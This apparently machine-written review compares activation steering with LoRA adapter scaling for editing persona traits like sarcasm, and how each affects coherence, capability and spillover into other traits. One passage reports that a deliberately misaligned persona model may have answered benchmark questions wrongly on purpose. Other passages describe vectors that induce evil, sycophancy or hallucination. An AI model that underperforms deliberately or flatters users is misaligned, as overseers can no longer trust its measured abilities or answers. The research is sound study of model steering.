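# Can a language model's persona traits be edited without harming its coherence? Activation steering and trait adapters compared

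## The question and its terms

A chat assistant built on a large language model may be formal or chatty, flattering or blunt. Developers usually set this manner with written instructions or further training. Researchers have also tried to strengthen or weaken a single trait (a describable tendency such as sarcasm, warmth or anxiety) more directly, by changing the model's internal numbers. In activation steering, they add a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it generates text. In adapter scaling, they train a small set of extra weights to produce the trait, then scale those weights up or down. It is an open question whether either technique can change a trait without changing the rest of the model.

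Suppose a user has washed a wool jumper at 60 degrees and asks whether it can be saved. A plain assistant might answer, "Partly. Soak it in lukewarm water with a little hair conditioner for half an hour, stretch it gently back into shape and dry it flat." A sarcastic one might answer, "Congratulations on the new jumper for your cat. If you'd rather wear it yourself, soak it in lukewarm water with hair conditioner for half an hour, stretch it gently and dry it flat. And do keep ignoring care labels, they're purely decorative." If a researcher pushes the sarcasm too far, the assistant may answer, "Oh WOW, a jumper, in WATER, how brilliantly, stunningly original of the water, truly the water of the century, oh the wow, so very washing."

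The last of these is invented, but it only slightly exaggerates real output. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. With sarcasm steering, the model answered in capitals and then produced a hyphenated chain of more than twenty words. With adapters for a sarcastic persona, the same model stayed readable and made jokes at the user's expense. They chose these two answers as an illustration, and the pair doesn't show whether weaker steering would have been just as readable.

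A persona here means the whole character a model presents, including its many traits. Maiya and colleagues describe each persona in about ten first-person statements and fine-tune the model until that character is its default, a procedure called character training. Their sarcastic adapter therefore adds traits besides sarcasm, which matters when comparing it with a vector for a single trait.

### Where the two edits act

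A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All the models discussed here are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn computes an update from this list and from information about earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tests steering on four models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

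Each layer only adds to this list, so a researcher can add to it too. A steering vector is a list of the same length, added at one or more layers while the model generates text. To build one, researchers usually take two sets of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses that name for vectors built this way for character traits, and describes a pipeline that needs only a plain-language definition of the trait as input. It focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, but does not cover sarcasm.

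To strengthen steering, the researcher multiplies the vector by a larger number before adding it. Multiplying by zero leaves the model as it was, and multiplying by a negative number pushes it away from the trait. Steering never changes the weights. If adding a vector makes a model sarcastic, this shows that the vector can control sarcasm, but it takes further evidence to show that the model itself computes with a sarcasm variable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this argument about honesty and refusal.

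An adapter changes the weights, the large grids of numbers that each layer uses to transform the residual stream. In the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), training freezes the original grid and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin grids. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a correction of rank 64 (the rank that Maiya and colleagues used) takes about 524,000, or 3 percent. The low rank confines the correction to 64 directions. Adapter scaling multiplies the correction by a number. At 1 the adapter works as trained, at 0 the original model returns, above 1 the adapter's effect grows, and below 0 the correction is reversed. Unlike a plain steering vector, which makes the same change at every token, an adapter makes a change that depends on the input.

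### Geometric, causal and functional separability

The claim that sarcasm is separable from the rest of a model can mean three things. Geometric separability means that the direction for sarcasm is at right angles (orthogonal) to the directions for other traits. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Causal separability means that changing sarcasm doesn't change any other trait. Functional separability means that the model keeps its abilities, from grammar to arithmetic, after the edit. Spillover is any unintended change caused by the edit.

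The number of dimensions in a model's activations limits how many concepts can be steered independently. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and concepts that do not logically interfere can have orthogonal directions under a suitably chosen measure of angle. Steering one concept should then leave the others unchanged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a simple counterexample: three independent concepts cannot all be mutually orthogonal in two dimensions, so moving one has to move another. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has far more room, but it can still hold only 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions.

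Measured personality directions are not orthogonal. For the Big Five, the standard set of human personality dimensions, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports cosines of 0.682 between extraversion and openness and −0.554 between agreeableness and neuroticism, although extraversion and conscientiousness are nearly independent at 0.036. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), from the same research group, removed the overlap algebraically in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*. On Llama 3 8B with the original vectors, steering openness up rather than down raised openness by 3.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. With all five vectors made exactly orthogonal, openness rose by 2.9 points and neuroticism fell by 3.0, so the side effect was still slightly larger than the intended effect.

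Some of that movement may come from the scoring, since GPT-4o-mini rated every trait and may well give a high calmness score to a response it rates as curious and open. But there is also a mechanical reason to expect real spillover. A steering vector is added at one layer, and later layers mix it with the other activations through operations that do not preserve angles, so two vectors that start at right angles can end up favouring the same words.

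Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found the same gap without relying on a judge's impressions. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then searched two small models for features, meaning components of the activations that track one concept. Most features they found did track only one, but turning a feature up also shifted other concepts. The intended effect averaged only 0.25 to 0.84 of the summed effects on the other concepts, depending on the model and the method of finding features. Steering two features at once gave almost exactly the sum of steering each alone, so the side effects came from each feature itself, not from interference between them. Voice and tense are very different from sarcasm, but if features that track one concept shift others even here, one should not assume that steering can isolate a trait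 as diffuse as a sense of humour.

The cosine between two behaviour directions weakly predicts whether steering one behaviour will raise or lower the other, and it barely predicts by how much. Raj compared the angles between pairs of directions with the measured side effects of steering, in 1,176 measurements covering seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal but not sarcasm. The rank correlation was 0.29, and it fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored signs and compared only sizes.

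Making the vectors orthogonal does not protect the model's abilities either. Bhandari and colleagues report that after they did this, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when they steered openness up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when they steered it down, though they took the figures from before the change from their earlier paper. Their explanation is that the overlap they removed was part of what the model needs to write well. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

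### Text coherence, general capability and persona consistency

"Coherence", like "separable", is a loose term. Text coherence means that a response is clear, on topic and well formed. The sarcastic jumper answer has text coherence, unlike the over-steered one. Researchers mostly measure it by asking a language model, called a judge model, to score the response, often out of 100.

General capability is performance on tests with checkable answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval uses a script to check whether a response follows instructions about its form. Steering can reduce general capability even when the text still reads well. Anthropic found that subtracting a persona vector from a fine-tuned model undid an unwanted trait but could lower the model's MMLU score. The effect also seems to depend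 on the trait. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compares task performance at the high and low settings of each Big Five trait, and reports an average impact of 11.96% for openness and 4.00% for neuroticism.

Steering can harm abilities that the benchmarks used to choose its strength don't test. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated loss on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within three percentage points, then ran tests that had not been used to make the choice. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 steering settings showed a clear drop on their own, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single setting.

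Persona consistency means that a model keeps the same character across turns, prompts and tasks. This is a problem even without editing. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, by Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, starts from the observation that models often drift out of character in long conversations. Maiya and colleagues tested consistency by adding an instruction to drop all role-play and answer naturally. They then used a small classifier to predict, from the response alone, which of 11 personas the model was supposed to have. In another test, the unedited model wrote the first reply, and the edited model wrote the next one when the user asked for more.

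A model can easily lose one of these properties while keeping others. If it fluently recommends boiling the jumper, the text is coherent but the model has lost some knowledge. If it is sarcastic about the jumper and earnest about the next question, it is inconsistent, though both answers may be excellent. The over-steered answer would probably score well on a persona classifier because its intended character is obvious.

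Judge models introduce errors of their own. Some are biased towards whichever response comes first, so Maiya and colleagues kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order. Swapping does not address a more serious concern, which is that GLM 4.5 Air judged coherence but had also written the example responses used to train the adapters. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based scoring may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters and other judges. Raj used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and did not check its scores against human ones.

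The wording of the judge's instructions matters as well. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reused a coherence prompt that required proper English. They had to change it to test whether steering makes a model answer in another language, because the original prompt would have counted a successful switch as a loss of coherence. Averages can also hide the worst failures. Raj removed 12 of 288 sets of responses before judging because at least one response in each never stopped, and all 12 came from one model, Llama 3.1.

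### Comparing methods at equal trait strength

Any method will produce coherent text at a low enough strength, because it hardly changes the model. A coherence score therefore means little without a measure of trait strength, usually a judge's score for how strongly the response shows the trait. The methods' own settings can't replace this measure, because a steering coefficient of 2 and an adapter scale of 2 aren't comparable.

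The remedy is to plot a trade-off curve, which shows the best text coherence or general capability a method can reach at each trait strength. To plot it, the researcher runs the method at many settings and scores trait strength and either coherence or capability each time. In a matched-strength comparison, the researcher compares two methods' curves at the same trait strength. The numbers below are invented.

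| Sarcasm score (0–100) | Coherence, method A | Coherence, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94 | 95 |
| 40 | 90 | 92 |
| 60 | 76 | 86 |
| 75 | 55 | 78 |

Comparing the coherence of two methods can mislead when they are set to different levels of sarcasm. Suppose one team publishes method A with a sarcasm score of 40 and a coherence score of 90, and another publishes method B with a sarcasm score of 75 and a coherence score of 78. A reader who sees only those results will prefer A, but A looks more coherent only because its team set it to be less sarcastic. At equal sarcasm, B is more coherent in every row of the table, and at a sarcasm score of 75 it leads by 23 points.

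Real curves of coherence against trait strength can also cross. Heyman and Vandeputte fix coherence and compare trait strength, rather than the reverse. On Qwen2.5 7B, they averaged trait scores over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. At a coherence of 80, a vector computed by subtracting averages scored 74.8, while a vector trained to reproduce trait-bearing responses scored 69.5. At the coherence level of ordinary prompting, the trained vector scored higher, with 51.8 against 34.8. Which vector is better therefore depends on how much coherence is needed, so a comparison at one matched level is not quite enough.

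Much of the literature still reports single points. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a typical tuning rule, which tries various layers and strengths and keeps the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75. This is a sensible way to pick a setting, but it places every vector close to the minimum coherence it allows. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe losses from a related kind of steering, but at only one strength, and leaves the full curve to future work. Raj comes closer to a full curve by reporting the largest behavioural change available when capability may fall by up to one, three and five percentage points.

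### Why sarcasm is a hard case

Formality would be an easier trait to study, because a formal answer and a casual one can contain the same facts. Sarcasm changes the literal meaning and the assistant's stance as well as the tone. The advice to keep ignoring care labels is wrong if taken literally, so the reader has to reverse it, and the assistant has gone from helping the user to mocking them. A judge that scores accuracy sentence by sentence, or treats politeness as part of quality, will give the answer a lower score for the sarcasm the researcher asked for.

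Helpfulness is harder still, because a sarcastic assistant need not give useful advice. The invented answer kept the tip about hair conditioner, but Maiya and colleagues describe their sarcastic assistant as one that jokes, pokes holes in nonsense and "deflects bad questions". An answer that mocked the user and gave no advice about the jumper might therefore have fit the persona as written. Maiya and colleagues argue that character training changes manner more than content, and illustrate this with several personas' refusals to help someone buy steroids. But the original model simply declined, while the sarcastic one made fun of the user and then pointed to legal supplements, so the content changed as well as the manner.

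Another of their personas shows how large the confusion can be. A deliberately misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.9% on MMLU, against 67.4% for the original. Maiya and colleagues note that the model may have given wrong answers on purpose, since its written character called for plausible but misleading advice. They did not run these benchmarks on the sarcastic persona.

A partial solution is to prompt the unedited model to be sarcastic and measure how much coherence it loses. Any loss that also appears under prompting probably comes from the trait, and any further loss at the same trait strength is more likely to come from the edit. Heyman and Vandeputte similarly use prompting as a reference level, though they did not test sarcasm. This reference is imperfect because models can overact when prompted, which Maiya and colleagues noticed more in Llama and Qwen than in Google's Gemma.

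## Theory: what activation edits and weight edits do to a model

Steering and adapter scaling both end up adding a vector to a model's internal state. Most of their theoretical differences arise because a steering vector is the same for every input, while an adapter's vector depends on the input.

### The formulas

If h is the residual stream at one layer, the steering vector v for sarcasm is

v = (mean of h over sarcastic responses) − (mean of h over sincere responses)

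Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength.

Averaging can weaken v, because the differences partly cancel if the step from sincere to sarcastic points in different directions for different examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two equally large differences in opposite directions average to zero. Deadpan understatement and gushing mock praise, both forms of sarcasm, may well move the activations in different directions.

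The effect of a given α also depends on the lengths of v and h, and h tends to be longer in larger models. A push of length 8 that is slight when h has length 200 is overwhelming when h has length 10. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore rescales v to length 1 and expresses the strength as a fraction of the length of h.

For an adapter, let W be the original weight matrix, which turns an input x into an output Wx, and let B and A be the two thin matrices that LoRA training learns. At scale s, the matrix becomes

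W′ = W + s·BA

The output then changes by s·BAx. (LoRA software usually includes a further constant factor, which s absorbs here.) To combine several adapters, the researcher adds their scaled products:

W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + …

The sum has to be taken over the products BA, because averaging the A matrices and the B matrices before multiplying gives a different result, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows. With two adapters at half strength each, averaging first gives each adapter's own product a weight of a quarter instead of a half, and adds the mixed products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which nobody trained. A similar mistake can spoil an inversion, since multiplying both A and B by −1 leaves their product, and so the adapter, unchanged.

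### A rank-1 adapter is a steering vector with variable strength

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the formula becomes

W′x = Wx + s(a·x)b

The term a·x is a single number that is large when the input resembles a, so the adapter always adds the direction b, but in an amount that depends on the input. Suppose a·x is 3 when a user asks about the ruined jumper and 0.2 when a user reports a death in the family. At s = 1, the adapter adds 3b in the first conversation and 0.2b in the second, while plain steering adds αv in both. If a·x were the same for every input, the two edits would be identical.

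An adapter of rank 64 adds 64 such directions, each with a strength that depends on the input and may be negative. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) uses this decomposition to show that equally large changes along different directions can have very different effects on a model's losses, so the size of an adapter is a poor guide to its effect. Researchers have also trained working trait adapters of rank 1.

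The match with steering is exact only where the adapted matrix writes directly into the residual stream. Adapters often modify other matrices too, and the directions added there pass through further operations before reaching the stream.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both edits into one formula. A linear layer computes Wh + b, where b is now the layer's bias, a fixed vector that it adds to every output. Steering changes the bias and LoRA changes the matrix:

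| Edit | What it changes | What it adds to the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | the bias | mΔb, the same for every input |
| LoRA adapter | the matrix | mBAh, which depends on the input |
| Direct fine-tuning of the layer | both | m(ΔWh + Δb) |

Here m is the strength, and ΔW and Δb are the changes to the matrix and the bias.

Making an edit depend on the input improved accuracy somewhat in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The study trained both kinds of edit on the residual stream at every layer, using six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and long inputs. With one fixed vector per layer, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning across four models. With a rank-1 edit, which has a fixed direction but computes its strength from the input, the gap was 0.9 to 2.8 points. The rank-1 edit did better on three of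 the four models and slightly worse on the smallest Llama. These tasks all had right answers, and the study did not test traits.

Even with more flexible edits, activation edits and weight edits are not interchangeable. A transformer layer's output is roughly x + W₂F(x), where x is the input, carried forward unchanged, and W₂F(x) is the layer's own contribution. Fine-tuning W₂ changes only the contribution, while a linear edit to the output changes both terms together. Adila and colleagues prove that, for fixed features F, combining the two edits allows changes that neither can make alone. They describe their link between the two as local and first-order, which means it may fail for large edits.

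### One response curve for three kinds of edit

Xu and colleagues then measured how models respond as the strength m changes. They applied vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using tasks on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

The study paired each question with two matched answers, one with the trait and one without. The "preference" score is the natural logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's. The "utility" score is the natural logarithm of the two answers' combined probability divided by the probability of everything else the model could write. Suppose the unedited model gives the sarcastic answer a probability of 0.10 and the sincere one 0.30. Preference is ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.1, and utility is ln(0.40/0.60), or −0.4. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.05,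 preference rises to 1.1 and utility falls to −1.4.

All three edits produced similar curves. Preference rose almost linearly at low strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as strength increased in either direction.

The utility score does not quite measure text coherence, however. In the example, the edited model puts 0.80 of its probability on answers other than the one the researchers supplied, and the score falls whether those answers are gibberish or better sarcasm.

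Xu and colleagues also trained edits with an objective, SPLIT, that rewards preference while protecting utility. On AxBench, a judge model rated the results for concept, instruction following and fluency, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score from 0 to 2. For Gemma, a difference-in-means vector scored 1.06, while a vector and a LoRA adapter trained with SPLIT scored 1.65 and 1.64. For Qwen, the scores were 1.00, 1.65 and 1.64. In these results, how the researchers obtained the edit affected the score far more than whether it was a vector or an adapter, although each score comes from a single setting rather than a trade-off curve.

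### First-order steering: turning an adapter into a vector

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) converts trained adapters into fixed steering vectors. Comparing the adapters with the vectors shows how much of an adapter's effect a fixed vector can reproduce.

They start from the sum of scaled adapters. For a given prompt x, the hidden state at some layer now depends only on the strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. A Taylor expansion approximates that dependence, near zero strength, with straight lines:

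h′(x, s) = h(x) + s₁·∂h′/∂s₁ + s₂·∂h′/∂s₂ + … + r(s)

The derivatives are taken at s = 0, and r(s) is the nonlinear remainder. Each derivative is a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, and it gives the direction in which the hidden state starts to move as one adapter is turned up. It is therefore a steering vector, with s₁ or s₂ as its strength. Together, the derivatives form the columns of the Jacobian matrix, one per adapter.

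These vectors still depend on the prompt. To get fixed vectors, Kunda and colleagues compute the Jacobian for many prompts and average the results. The average is the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to the individual Jacobians.

This procedure introduces two errors. The first is the remainder, which Taylor's theorem bounds:

size of r(s) ≤ ½ · C · (size of s)²

C measures how sharply the hidden state's path curves at its sharpest point between zero and s. Suppose an adapter has a linear effect of 2 at strength 1, and C is 1. The error is then at most 0.5, a quarter of the linear effect. At strength 2, the linear effect doubles to 4, but the bound quadruples to 2, half the linear effect. If the path curves more sharply between strengths 1 and 2 than it did before, C increases and the bound more than quadruples. The true error may be much smaller than the bound.

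The second error comes from averaging. Its bound depends on how much the activations vary and how fast the Jacobian changes between them. Averaging would introduce no error for an adapter that makes the same change for every prompt.

Kunda and colleagues also propose HeRD-Merging, a way of combining adapters that is meant to keep both errors small. It adds a small correction matrix to the usual sum for every combination of two or more behaviours, multiplied by the product of their strengths. They first train the corrections so that the combined model's word probabilities blend those of the separate models, then tune the size of each correction to reduce curvature. The products are all zero when only one behaviour is switched on, so HeRD-Merging doesn't help someone who wants sarcasm alone.

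The researchers tested three behaviours in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 E2B: answering through an overblown analogy, answering in bullet points and writing in archaic, pompous language. They did not test sarcasm. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training examples of each behaviour, and the researchers trained a rank-8 adapter on each set. They then generated 100 answers for each of the eight on-off combinations of the three behaviours and used trained classifiers to check whether each behaviour was present.

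With steering at a single layer, first-order vectors from plainly summed adapters produced the intended behaviours 42.6% of the time on average, and HeRD-Merging raised this to 46.4%. The difference-in-means vector scored 27.4%. The best rival method was Linear-AcT, which fits a separate linear adjustment to each activation, at 30.3%, followed by RepE at 24.1%, ODESteer at 23.2% and RE-Control at 12.9%. Most of HeRD-Merging's lead comes from Qwen, where it beat the best rival by 39.3 points, compared with 3.3 on Mistral and 0.7 on Gemma. The rival methods ran with the settings recommended in their original papers, so some may have been too weak or too strong for these models.

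To see what the linear approximation loses, one has to compare the first-order vectors with the adapters they came from, both applied at all layers. With plainly summed adapters, the average percentages were:

| Model | Adapters themselves | First-order vectors | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 89.4 | 76.4 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7 | 32.6 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

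HeRD-Merging barely changed the losses, which were 11.2, 43.5 and 34.2 points.

Analogies fell the most, from 77.5% to 0.3% on Mistral, where bullet points fell only from 91.2% to 64.1%. One explanation is that bullet points look alike in every answer, whereas an analogy, like sarcasm, has to fit the question, so a vector averaged over many questions loses it. But on Qwen analogies fell only from 82.8% to 69.8%, and on Mistral a vector at a single layer produced more of them (17.1%) than vectors at all layers did, so some of the loss may come from steering too many layers at once. Using each prompt's own Jacobian instead of the average would show how much of the loss comes from averaging.

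These results also don't measure coherence. The scores record only whether a behaviour was present, so a fluent archaic answer and a garbled one could both count as successes.

### A toy calculation of spillover

Let the unit vectors u and w be the directions for sarcasm and hostility, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. A trait's "reading" is the hidden state's component along its direction. Steering by 8 along u raises the sarcasm reading by 8 and the hostility reading by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

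To prevent this, the researcher can subtract the overlap and use u − 0.3w, which has no component along w. This new vector has length √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. If the researcher rescales it to length 1 and steers by 8 again, the hostility reading does not change and the sarcasm reading rises by 7.6, which is 95% of the original effect.

How much of the effect is lost depends heavily on the overlap. At a cosine of 0.8, the same procedure keeps √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the effect, so sarcasm rises by only 4.8. At 0.682, the cosine reported for extraversion and openness, it would keep 73%. The researcher can recover the full effect with a larger push, but at a cosine of 0.8 this means a push of 13.3 instead of 8.

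### How later layers bring the spillover back

This procedure keeps the hostility reading unchanged only at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, because later layers do not preserve angles. Even a purely linear layer can map two perpendicular directions to directions that are no longer perpendicular.

A nonlinear layer can also make the spillover appear suddenly. Suppose a unit in a later layer adds the sarcasm and hostility readings and subtracts 6. If the result is positive, the unit adds it to the hostility direction; otherwise, it adds nothing. With both readings at 1, the unit adds nothing. A push of 3 along a cleaned sarcasm direction gives 4 + 1 − 6 = −1, so the unit still adds nothing. A push of 8 gives 9 + 1 − 6 = 4, so hostility rises by 4 even though the vector contained none. A researcher who tested only the weaker push would miss the spillover. A model could plausibly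 learn such a unit because sarcasm and hostility often occur together in text.

The effect of an added vector also depends on the prompt. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use gated layers, in which the model makes two transformed copies of the input and multiplies one by the other. Adila and colleagues show that such a layer multiplies the effect of a small added vector by quantities computed from the rest of the input. The same sarcasm vector may therefore produce hostility in one conversation and not in another.

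The effects of adapters pass through the same later layers, so they can spill over into other traits in the same way. But adapters have an advantage because training adjusts them based on the model's final output. If the training examples are sarcastic but friendly, training can correct for hostility that arises in later layers. Calculating a difference-in-means vector involves no such correction, though a vector trained on finished text could have the same advantage.

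### Why strong edits break text

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses how steering strength, α, affects an idealised, perfectly trained model in which each concept is a separate set of words. When α is small, the model's error in predicting text, measured as cross-entropy, rises in proportion to α². The increase has no linear term because training has already brought the error to a minimum, where the slope is zero. Weak steering therefore adds little error, and doubling a small α makes the added error about four times as large.

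In the same idealised model, the probability of most sarcastic words would rise with α, then fall as a handful of words gain most of the probability. This fits the over-steered jumper answer, with its repeated "wow" and "water".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 real models and 12 concepts, including humorous and impolite but not sarcastic. They found that the probabilities of individual words rose and fell as predicted, and that cross-entropy curves were U-shaped around zero. However, they measured cross-entropy on ordinary web text. A fluently sarcastic model should also predict such text less well, so some of the measured increase may reflect the trait rather than a loss of coherence.

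None of this says what goes wrong inside the model at high strength. Researchers have proposed several causes.

Xu and colleagues suggest that steering pushes activations outside the range the model learned to handle, so that later layers can't decode them properly. They assume that the model's reliability falls with distance from this range, but they did not measure that distance. Instead, they fit a curve based on the assumption to their data. The fit is very good, with R² above 0.95 in most cases, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, and many smooth formulas would fit just as well.

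Two other works come closer to testing this explanation. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a generative model of typical activations and uses it to keep steered activations within the usual range. This helps most at high steering strength, as expected under the explanation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) provides some evidence against it. The paper compares strong suppression of one feature with weaker suppression of several features together. Both edits turned the hidden state by the same angle (a cosine of 0.64 with the original) and lengthened it by similar factors, 1.57 and 1.50. One edit produced stock phrases about strategy, the other produced placeholder text, and random directions with matching geometry produced different results from either. Distance from the original state therefore doesn't determine what kind of damage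 occurs, though it could still determine whether damage occurs, since both edits reduced the diversity of the text. The comparison also matches the edits on distance from the original state, which is not the same as distance from the usual range.

Another proposed cause is unrelated content in v. A difference in means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of responses, so if the sarcastic ones are also shorter, ruder and fuller of exclamation marks, v contains those differences too. They may go unnoticed at low strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list the words that become most likely at a strength of 200. For the humour vector, these include "comedic", "silly" and "hilarious", but also "fidget", and for the optimism vector, "cheerful" but also "religious". These lists suggest that unrelated content is present, but testing whether it is a cause would require comparing a cleaner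 vector with the original at equal trait strength. The lists also show that a vector may contain the topic of humour more than the ability to be funny, since words like "hilarious" describe humour without being funny themselves.

Normalisation is the third candidate. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. Suppose h has length 10. Adding a vector of length 8 at right angles gives a total length of 12.8, and after rescaling, the original content has 78% of its former size. Adding one of length 40 leaves it with 24%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the prompt loses all influence and the output depends only on v. They confirmed one consequence of this on real models, that cross-entropy levels off at very high strength. This shows that normalisation governs the extreme case,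 but not that it causes text to first become incoherent as strength increases.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested a related idea, that steering does harm by making the hidden state longer. They controlled the hidden state's direction and length separately in seven models, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Contrary to this idea, holding the length fixed at their highest steering strength made the harm worse, and letting it grow by 20% gave the lowest perplexity. Modest increases in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 while barely changing the steering effect.

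Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state leaves more room for other information. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because the next layer rescales its input and so receives the same numbers whatever the length. A more likely explanation is that the updates from later layers, which keep their usual size, make up a smaller part of a longer state and disturb it less. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

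Normalisation can also weaken steering without breaking the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traces the poor performance of a vector at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math 7B to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. Inserting a vector just after that step largely restored the effect.

### Predictions that experiments can check

1. At low strength, the trait should grow in proportion to the strength and the error on ordinary text in proportion to its square. Halving a weak edit should therefore halve the sarcasm and remove about three quarters of the damage.

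2. Under very strong steering, answers to unrelated questions should converge on the same few words. An adapter with a rank above 1 should resist this for longer, because the direction it adds, BAx, still varies with the input however large s becomes. That argument covers a single adapted matrix, and adapters in every layer could behave differently.

3. An adapter and its first-order vector should grow apart as the strength rises. The size of the gap at low strength is informative too. The error from curvature becomes negligible there, even relative to the edit, while the error from averaging remains a constant fraction of it. If the two already behave differently at a strength of 0.1, averaging is to blame.

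4. Removing the overlap between sarcasm and hostility should work best for weak edits and for edits at late layers, which leave fewer layers in which the hostility can return.

5. If activations outside the usual range cause the breakdown, distance from that range should predict incoherence better than α does, for random directions as well as for sarcasm. If unrelated content in v causes it, a vector built from pairs of responses that differ only in sarcasm should give more coherent text than an ordinary one at the same sarcasm score.

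## Experiments that vary the strength of activation steering

A direct way to test whether steering harms a model is to raise the steering coefficient gradually and record how the trait and the model's other behavior change. In most of these experiments, coherence or capability falls as the coefficient rises. The trait gets stronger at first, but often weakens again with enough steering. Results vary more on how high the coefficient can go before the losses matter, partly because researchers measure different losses.

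### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Anthropic extracted persona vectors from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with a pipeline that generates its own prompts to elicit responses with and without each trait. To check that the vectors control the traits, the researchers added them to the models' activations during text generation. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. Humour, the closest of the seven traits to sarcasm, received less attention than these three.

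MMLU scores fell when Anthropic subtracted persona vectors from models that had picked up unwanted traits during fine-tuning. Some of the training data looked harmless, such as a set of maths problems with wrong answers, but a model trained on that set began to show evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

To avoid this loss of capability, Anthropic used preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the evil behaviour in the training data, fine-tuning is less likely to build that trait into the weights. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Models trained this way kept their good behaviour with little or no loss on MMLU. One likely reason the loss was smaller is that no vector alters the activations when the model is in use.

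Developers cannot use preventative steering to turn a trait up or down after training, though. They could use it only during training, for example to keep a model from becoming sarcastic while it learns from sarcastic forum posts.

Amplifying a trait may also do more damage than suppressing it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B in both directions and found that coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when the vector pushed towards an extreme persona than towards neutral behaviour. The IFEval score did not reflect the early stages of this collapse. Anthropic's MMLU losses came from suppressing traits, so they may understate the damage from making an assistant more sarcastic.

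### Trait strength and coherence across 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how steering strength affects 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours include personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits such as double spacing. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or neutral behaviour. They combined each prompt with 20 questions and computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 15. They steered with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

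As the steering coefficient increased, the trait score typically rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate value and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Stronger steering helped only a minority of behaviours, mostly those involving format and style. Steering towards public figures worked worst, and the quality of those responses declined early.

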